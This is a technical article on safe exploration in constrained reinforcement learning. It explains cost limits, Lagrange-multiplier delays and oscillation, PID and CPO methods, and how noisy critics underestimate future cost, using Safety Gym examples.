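# Safe Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Value Underestimation Bias

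## What constrained reinforcement learning asks of an agent while it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost for unsafe events such as collisions, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. To learn, the agent must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them turn out to be unsafe. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping cost within the limit during learning. Current algorithms often exceed the limit during training. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify a key cause, which is that the agent's learned estimates of future cost are too low.

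### A robot among hazards

In one example task, a small robot drives on a flat floor with a goal and circular hazard zones around it. When the robot reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. At each time step $t$, the robot's sensors describe its situation as a state $s_t$, with details such as its speed and its distance to the goal and the nearest hazards. The agent picks an action $a_t$, which sets how hard to drive and how sharply to turn. The simulator then returns the next state, a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The reward is positive for progress towards the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and another starts with everything in a new place.

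A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two totals describe how good and how dangerous a policy is:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the randomness in the starting layout, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step inside a hazard 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one now.

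A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the distribution of starting states, the reward and cost functions, the discount factor, and a cost limit $d$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The agent's problem is then

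$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The constraint matters only if breaking it earns more reward. Otherwise, an agent could ignore cost and still end up safe. For the robot, breaking it usually does earn more, since the straight line to the goal often runs through a hazard. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. Many algorithms handle tempting policies with an adjustable weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost drops below it.

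### Why a limit and not a penalty

Researchers had worked on safe exploration for years before Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed it among five practical problems for the field. They worried that common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid danger. A robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground. Engineers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre for a helicopter that gets too low, and this works as long as they know in advance the few things that can go wrong, but they probably don't know this for an agent running a power grid. Amodei and colleagues suggested building a suite of toy environments where careless agents come to harm but the dangers follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could foresee them.

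Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the benchmark suite Safety Gym and proposed the constrained formulation as the field's standard. The main alternative, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event, requires the designer to choose a penalty before training, when nobody can tell which one will produce acceptable behaviour. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

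Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, so any mistake in specifying what is dangerous moves there. Ray and colleagues answer that agents can learn costs from human feedback just as they learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a person should carry over from one task to the next. This is a conjecture about how convenient costs are to specify, and it only partly answers the objection, because an agent that respects its limit has kept down only the events that the cost function counts.

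### How the agent estimates what it cannot see

The robot observes only the cost of the current step, so to avoid a hazard it needs to predict future costs. It does this with the cost value $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted sum of costs from state $s$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The reward value $Q_R^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for rewards. A robot heading at speed towards a hazard has a high cost value even while its current cost is 0.

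Agents learn these values with critics, which are usually neural networks: a cost critic for cost values, a reward critic for reward values. A critic could wait for the episode to end and add up what happened. Most critics update sooner than that, after a single step:

$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow Q_C(s,a) + \alpha\big[c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a') - Q_C(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the critic's estimate is 2.0, the robot incurs a cost of 1, and the estimate for the next state is 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $1 + 2.97 = 3.97$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves up to about 2.2. The target contains another estimate, a feature that goes by the name of bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn quickly. It also lets an error about one state leak into the estimates for every state that leads there.

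A second network, the actor, represents the policy. Training then runs as a loop:

1. The actor drives the robot, and the agent records each step as a transition: state, action, reward, cost, next state.
2. Both critics update their estimates from recorded transitions.
3. The actor shifts towards actions with high estimated reward value and low estimated cost value.
4. The weight on cost goes up or down, and the loop starts again.

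The actor's only information about future danger comes from the cost critic. Early in training, the critic has been trained on little data, but the robot still relies on the critic's predictions to drive.

Algorithms differ in which transitions they use at step 2. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just gathered, then discard it. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or thirty full episodes, for each such batch with their simpler robots. Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a replay buffer and draw on them repeatedly. In the navigation experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), the buffer holds a million transitions and each update samples 256 of them. Reuse is appealing where safety matters because, as Ray and colleagues point out, an agent without a replay buffer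 or a model of its surroundings must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. Yet Li and colleagues report that most existing safe methods are on-policy, because off-policy ones have struggled to respect cost limits.

There is a further wrinkle in comparing a critic with a limit. Designers state limits as a plain total, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, while critics estimate discounted sums. For episodes of $T$ steps, Li and colleagues convert an episode limit $d_{\text{ep}}$ into a limit on the cost value with

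$$d = d_{\text{ep}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $d_{\text{ep}} = 25$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives 2.5. The conversion is exact when cost is spread evenly across the episode, but it can be far off otherwise. Discounted from the first step, 25 unsafe steps total about 22 if they come at the very start of an episode and close to zero if they come at the very end.

### What a limit on the average allows

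The CMDP constraint applies to expected cost, so it only loosely limits the cost of any single episode. With no discounting and a limit of 25, a robot that spends 30 steps inside hazards in three episodes out of four, and 10 steps in the fourth, averages exactly 25. It satisfies the constraint even though it exceeds 25 in 75% of its episodes. The average is also 25 if the robot spends no steps in hazards in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Because costs are never negative, the constraint does loosely limit how often high-cost episodes can occur, since at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more.

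Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compared the average cost of an episode with the cost of the worst episodes. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). On the robot-and-hazards task, one standard algorithm had a mean cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but a worst-tenth average of 139. On a box-pushing task, another algorithm had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. Each figure comes from three training runs, so the ratios are rough, but gaps of seven- and tenfold are unlikely to be noise. Not every gap was this large. One algorithm that kept a four-legged runner under a speed limit had a mean of 2.9 and a worst-tenth average of 6.1, both comfortably safe.

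A designer who cares about single episodes can require every episode to stay within $d$, or set a stricter limit that applies to every step. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a constraint that applies at every step, indefinitely. Halting an episode just before the robot hits something does not satisfy this constraint. A fast robot a few centimetres from a hazard can no longer stop in time, so the agent has to avoid that state as well. Xu and colleagues note that per-step constraints are harder to satisfy and that fewer researchers have studied them. Most of the evidence on biased cost estimates concerns limits on the average.

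### Two families of test task

The robot among hazards is PointGoal1, a benchmark task from Safety Gym. The suite has three robots: Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The tasks are to reach goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Besides hazard zones, the floor may hold fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 tasks have more of these than level 1 tasks. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route. By default, an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1 per step. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode, which lets the robot be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps.

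In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software it depended on was no longer supported, and added the second family of tasks, running under a speed limit. Simulated bodies such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant earn reward for speed, and in most experiments each step above a set speed incurs a cost of 1. The cost limit is again usually 25.

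In both families, the reward strongly encourages unsafe behavior. When Ji and colleagues trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, its cost reached 1.9 times the limit on PointGoal1, 16 times on a button task with the Car robot, and 38 times with the running Ant. Each step over the speed limit has a cost of 1, so the Ant was speeding on about 958 steps out of 1,000. The two families give a cost critic different data to learn from. A runner incurs a cost on every step it goes too fast, and it controls its speed directly, while navigation costs are sparse and depend on where the hazards are.

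Comparing results across papers takes some care. Ji and colleagues describe the speed cost as the speed itself, although their results stay just below 40 times the limit, the total that a cost of 1 on all 1,000 steps would produce. Li and colleagues report that at least one earlier set of experiments did use raw speed, which gives the critic a much denser signal. Their own limit for the running tasks is 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. Their navigation limit of 10 permits the same share of unsafe time as the usual 25, because their episodes have 400 steps, each 2.5 times as long.

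### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Training produces a long series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$. Xu and colleagues call the requirement safe deployment if the constraint applies only to the last policy, and safe exploration if it applies to all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the stricter requirement in CMDP terms: every policy the agent executes must have an expected cost of at most $d$, though individual episodes may exceed $d$. Even this requirement permits considerable harm. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, and a run that met the limit exactly throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

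Researchers therefore need to measure both training cost, which the agent incurs while it collects data, and test cost, which the learned policy incurs in separate evaluation episodes. Li and colleagues treat the two as identical for on-policy methods, because the policy being trained also collects the data. That holds only if the test keeps the policy's randomness. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, remove it by evaluating each policy on its average action. The two costs can differ greatly for off-policy methods, many of which collect data with a policy that deliberately explores more than the one being trained.

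In a driving experiment by Li and colleagues, two off-policy algorithms that explored differently learned to cross an intersection without traffic lights. They had fairly similar numbers of collisions in 2,000 test drives, 18 and 12, but during training they had 3,589 and 1,123 collisions and road departures, respectively. Each algorithm was trained only once, so the ratio could change if the experiment were repeated, but the test results alone would not have shown the difference in training.

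*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark comparisons report only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues had recommended also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run is within the limit on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025. Suppose a run of 10,000 episodes incurs a cost of 200 per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 20 per episode after that. Its final policy meets the limit, but its cost rate is 0.038, about 50% above the limit.

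Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A very long run can have a low rate despite a disastrous start. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can also have the same rate as one that stays at 25 throughout, so the curve of training cost over time contains information that the rate omits.

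## How violations arise even when cost estimates are accurate

An agent could exceed its cost limit for hundreds of training episodes even if its cost critic were perfectly accurate for every state and action. Underestimation, which Gao and colleagues blame for violations, is therefore not the only possible cause.

### An untrained policy acting at random

Training usually starts from a policy network with random weights, which has no information about hazards. Even an accurate critic cannot prevent the first violations, because it only predicts the costs of the current policy. Its predictions change how the robot drives only after the agent uses them to update the policy.

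The first violations may also come late in training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe strip. Under a standard algorithm, the robot roughly kept to its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

Random actions add to the cost. In these experiments, the network outputs an average action and a spread, and the robot draws its action from a bell curve with that average and spread. Suppose the average action takes the robot just outside a hazard, but the randomness pushes it inside on 4% of steps. Its cost is then 40 per 1,000-step episode, against a limit of 25. Even if the critic predicts this cost correctly, the agent still needs several updates to learn to give hazards more room or to act less randomly.

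### The Lagrangian method and its delay

Algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier combine reward and cost in one objective, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The agent maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ over policies and minimizes it over the multiplier $\lambda$. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ raises $\lambda$ when cost is above the limit, because the bracket is then positive, and lowers $\lambda$ when cost is below the limit.

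A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. With $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network and $\eta$ and $K_I$ for the two step sizes, they are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_R(\pi_{\theta_k}) - \lambda_k J_C(\pi_{\theta_k})\big],$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,[J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) - d\,]\big).$$

On-policy methods usually compute $J_C$ in the second update from the episodes they have just collected, so the multiplier depends on measured cost and the critic's errors do not affect it directly.

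Suppose the limit is 25, the robot's cost is 60, and $K_I$ is 0.01, the step size that Achiam and colleagues chose for their primal-dual baseline. Suppose also that shortcuts through hazards earn so much reward that only a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost at 25. For simplicity, let the cost stay at 60 until $\lambda$ reaches 2. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises by $0.01 \times (60-25) = 0.35$ per update, so it takes six updates to reach 2. If each update uses a batch of thirty episodes, the robot drives 180 episodes at a cost of 60 before the penalty is large enough to bring the cost down to the limit. In those episodes it spends 10,800 steps inside hazards, while the limit would have allowed 4,500.

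The delay also depends on how large the rewards are. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required multiplier ten times larger. With that change, $\lambda$ in the example would have to reach 20, which takes 58 updates. Stooke et al. corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, training then went almost identically with rewards ten times larger or ten times smaller.

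The multiplier could start high instead of at zero. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. The protection also doesn't last, because the multiplier falls while the agent is safe and may be low again by the time the agent learns a new, riskier skill. They explain the spike when their four-legged robot learned to run in this way.

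### Overshoot and oscillation

Once $\lambda$ passes 2, the robot starts to change its behaviour, but each policy update changes it only a little. If the cost falls by 7 per update, through 53, 46, 39 and 32 to 25, it stays above the limit until the last of these updates, so $\lambda$ keeps rising, by another 0.70 in total. When the cost reaches 25, $\lambda$ is 2.80, well above the 2 that would hold the cost there.

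The robot now becomes too cautious. Its cost drops below the limit of 25, and the multiplier $\lambda$ can fall only while the cost stays below that limit. By the time $\lambda$ is back at 2, the cost is well under the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps falling and shortcuts become worthwhile again. The cost climbs back over the limit and the cycle repeats. The multiplier peaks just as the cost crosses the limit on its way down, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in their training curves and recognised it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to the sum of past errors.

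The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats training as continuous motion. Write $x$ for the parameters, $f(x)$ for the quantity to minimise (here, negative reward), $g(x)$ for the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ for the multiplier's step size. The two updates then combine into

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

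The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit like a spring, and $A$ acts as friction. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning it resists motion in every direction, the system settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate many times first.

A larger step size makes the multiplier react sooner. On DoggoGoal2, a navigation task for the four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising $K_I$ made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but also lowered the reward. Their results on a button-pressing task suggest why. With $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the agent could not learn steadily from reward. A slow multiplier also has theoretical support, because the standard convergence proofs for these methods assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy.

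*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens if the agent picks the best multiplier for its current policy instead of adjusting it gradually. With the policy fixed, the Lagrangian depends on $\lambda$ only through the term $\lambda(d - J_C)$, so it is minimized at $\lambda = 0$ when the cost $J_C$ is below the limit $d$ and at the largest permitted $\lambda$ when the cost is above it. The multiplier therefore flips between these extremes each time the cost crosses the limit, even if the agent knows the cost exactly.

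Their own rule responds smoothly. It adds two averages of the episode costs, one plain and one weighted toward the episodes that score best after the penalty, and penalizes the agent once the sum exceeds $d$. If all episodes cost the same, the penalty starts at half the limit, before any violation. The drawback is that the designer has to set a strength parameter. The proof that the agent settles on the best policy at the limit requires this parameter to match the task's ideal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

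### Damping the multiplier with PID control

Engineers have long used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers to keep temperatures and speeds at a set level. Stooke and colleagues applied the same idea to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, $I_k$ is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if cost fell. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary multiplier.

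In the worked example, adding $K_P = 0.05$ brings the multiplier to $0.05 \times 35 + 0.01 \times 35 = 2.10$ after one batch instead of six. The proportional part then shrinks as the cost falls, so the multiplier is less likely to overshoot. In the spring equation, a proportional part of strength $\beta$ adds the matrix $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can only add friction. The integral part is still needed to keep $\lambda$ at 2, because the proportional part is zero when the cost is at the limit. The derivative part acts while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

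Stooke and colleagues added these terms to PPO and trained agents on Safety Gym tasks. With the ordinary multiplier, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. On the button-pressing task with the four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and reward remained good. They also varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude on four tasks, with four runs per setting, and added up how far cost exceeded the limit over each run. The proportional term reduced this total on every task when $K_I$ was below 0.1. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button-pressing task. All of these agents had the same kinds of critic as the baseline, so the improvement came from the multiplier alone.

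Later comparisons found smaller benefits. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a navigation task with the Car robot, mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares both with a newer controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC estimates how the agent's learning is raising or lowering the cost, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel that effect. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. The table gives the percentage of training spent in violation for two on-policy algorithms (PPO and TRPO) and two off-policy ones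 (DDPG and TD3).

| Algorithm | Box-pushing: ordinary | PID | ADRC | Racing car: ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID beat the ordinary multiplier in seven of the eight comparisons, though usually only modestly, and ADRC beat both in all eight. These percentages are imprecise, since Zhang and colleagues report 64% here and 87% in a separate test of their settings for the ordinary multiplier with TRPO on the racing-car task. Still, the gap between ordinary and ADRC multipliers is large for the on-policy algorithms, which suggests that slow or unstable multipliers cause a good share of their violations. In a further test with PPO on the racing car, removing the gradual target, which tolerates some excess early in training,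 raised the share of training in violation from 33% to 65%.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to avoid waiting for a multiplier to adjust, so it computes a new one from scratch for each policy update. Before each update, CPO predicts how the change will affect cost and looks for the best change that keeps the predicted cost within the limit.

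The prediction uses the cost advantage, $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much more future cost action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average action. If $\rho_k$ is the distribution of states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits, CPO solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \varphi,$$

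where $A_R$ is the same quantity for reward. The last condition defines the trust region. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with identical probabilities and grows as they differ.

The trust region is necessary because the prediction can be wrong even if every advantage is exactly right. The prediction averages over the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy will visit others. Suppose the old policy rarely enters a cluttered corner of the floor, and the new one often drives there to reach a goal. The prediction gives almost no weight to the danger in that corner, although it will strongly affect the next batch. The trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that both visit similar states.

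Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. With $x = \theta - \theta_k$ for the change in weights, $g$ and $b$ for the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ for the curvature of the divergence, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \varphi.$$

The linearised cost constraint is a flat boundary with the permitted changes on one side, and the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the permitted side, CPO ignores cost for this update. If the boundary cuts through it, CPO takes the best point on the permitted side. If the cost is so far over the limit that no point in the ellipsoid is permitted, CPO makes a recovery step,

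$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\varphi}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which reduces cost as much as the trust region allows and ignores reward. In every case, CPO then checks the proposed step against the collected data and shortens it if necessary.

Under CPO, the earlier robot with a cost of 60 starts to recover after the first batch. If each step lowers the cost by 7, as before, the robot collects five batches above the limit, compared to ten with the ordinary multiplier.

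### What the bound on CPO's violations guarantees

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one CPO update can miss:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess can be as much as $0.1414 \times 0.99 / 0.0001 \approx 1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in the paper's experiments, it is about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$.

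The bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. If each step costs at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound rules out nothing once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.07. A single state where the new policy changes expected future cost by a tenth of an unsafe step is enough to exceed that threshold. The usual limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.002 for the bound to guarantee no more than double that.

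Under this bound, errors do not accumulate across updates. It limits how far a policy's cost can exceed $d$, rather than the previous policy's cost, so the bound is the same after a hundred updates as after one. A smaller trust region also tightens it. But the proof assumes that CPO solves the original problem exactly, with exact advantages, so it does not cover the linearised version, estimates from limited data, or recovery steps. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, provided that the first policy meets it, but they expected its steps to be too small to be practical. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduces a method with stricter constraints, encounters the same problem and also uses a trust region instead.

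Researchers disagree about how well CPO works in practice. Achiam and colleagues tested it with three simulated robots on running and collecting tasks. CPO held cost close to the limit throughout training, while their primal-dual baseline often overshot or overcorrected. In most of these tasks, though, they added a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state to the cost, which gave the agents a safety margin.

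Ray and colleagues left out this prediction when they tested CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks, and the ranking reversed. At the end of training, CPO exceeded the limit by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO did, while the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO exceeded it by 2.6% and 1.8% as much. CPO also earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian version, as one would expect from an agent that breaks its limit. Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors in CPO's update. That is plausible, but they did not measure those errors separately, and low cost estimates could produce the same result.

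According to *CSPO* (2026), a 2025 successor called C-TRPO refines the trust region by building the cost constraint into the measure of distance between policies, which makes its updates conservative near the cost limit. C-TRPO still needs a recovery step for when the policy becomes unsafe.

### When another policy gathers the data

Off-policy methods have an additional problem, because the policy they optimise may not be the one that drives the robot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software library for training self-driving agents, give the usual off-policy multiplier update:

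$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_C(s,\pi(s)) - d\,\big]\Big).$$

The average is over states in the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$, many of them visited by older policies. The actions are the ones the current policy $\pi$ would choose without exploration.

Suppose the learned policy passes every hazard with a few centimetres to spare, but exploratory variation pushes the robot into a hazard on 4% of steps. A perfect critic correctly gives the learned policy a cost value of zero, so the multiplier falls to zero even though the robot incurs a cost of 40 per episode during training. The algorithm applies the limit only to the learned policy, while the exploring policy controls the robot. To reduce training cost, it would have to apply the limit to the exploring policy as well.

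The multiplier also changes slowly in these methods. SafeRL-Kit's default step size is 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy, because the policy has to change faster than the multiplier. A steady cost of 60 per episode corresponds to a discounted cost of about 6, which is 3.5 above the discounted limit. With that excess, $\lambda$ takes about 57,000 updates to reach 2, or 57 episodes at one update per step.

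### Which violations a learner has to risk

In the worked example, the ordinary multiplier leaves the robot above the limit for ten batches. The first batch is needed to measure the robot's cost, which is 60. During the next five, the measured cost is already over the limit, but the penalty is still too small. These five batches add 5,250 unsafe steps beyond what the limit allows, which a faster multiplier or CPO would avoid. The last four occur because each update can change the policy only so much. Larger updates would shorten this phase but make the predicted cost less reliable.

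If the agent doesn't know in advance which parts of the floor are hazards, it has to enter some of them to find out, however good its algorithm is. But these violations need not go on forever. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among machines, some of them unsafe. They proved that it can identify every unsafe machine after a finite expected number of rounds. However, it may also discard some safe machines, and the faster it decides, the more likely this becomes. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the result to tasks with many states, where the agent receives a signal whenever it has caused damage.

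Agents with prior knowledge can do better, and it helps if that knowledge errs on the side of caution. In an experiment in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents refused any action with an estimated risk above 1%. An agent that started with a correct estimate of the chance of slipping into an unsafe state behaved much less safely than one with a different starting belief, probably because it accepted moves that the other would have rejected as too risky.

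People can also supply the knowledge directly. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a user labelled imagined situations as safe or unsafe, and the agent learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test data without visiting one during training. The comparison agents also tended to avoid unsafe states during training, but without labels they never learned to recognise those states, and they crashed often once deployed.

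## Why minimising a noisy estimate makes costs look too low

The violations in the worked example happened with a perfect critic, but real critics make errors. Even if the errors for each action average out to zero, an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to choose one whose error is negative. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described this effect for rewards, where the agent looks for the highest estimate. Gao and colleagues apply the same argument to costs.

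### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The critic's estimate for action $a$ is $\hat Q_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a$, where $Q_C$ is the true cost value and the noise $\epsilon_a$ has mean zero. Let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate on the list cannot be higher than the estimate for $a^*$, so

$$\min_a \hat Q_C(s,a) \;\le\; \hat Q_C(s,a^*) \;=\; \min_a Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_{a^*}.$$

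Averaging over the noise removes the last term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q_C(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

The proof assumes only that the noise has zero mean. The noise can have any distribution, and the errors for different actions can be dependent. The two sides are equal only if $a^*$ always has the lowest estimate.

For example, suppose the robot can pass a hazard on the left or on the right, and the true cost value is 3 either way. For each side, the critic's estimate is independently 2 or 4 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 2 unless both are 4, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2.5$. If the robot picks the side with the lower estimate, its estimated cost is therefore 0.5 below the true value on average.

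The lower of two estimates is their average minus half the distance between them. If two actions are equally costly and their estimates have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, that distance averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the lower estimate falls below the true cost by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\sigma$. This shortfall grows with the number of actions, but at a slowing rate. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures of $1.03\sigma$ for four options and $1.54\sigma$ for ten.

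Equal costs are the worst case, because then noise alone decides which action looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. The average error in the estimate for the chosen option was $0.85\sigma$ with no gap between the options, $0.54\sigma$ with a gap of one standard deviation, $0.21\sigma$ with two and $0.07\sigma$ with three. Their original article gave $0.22\sigma$ for a gap of one standard deviation because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than they first thought. These figures compare the estimate with the true value of the chosen option rather than the best option, which is the relevant comparison for safety because the robot incurs the cost of the action it takes.

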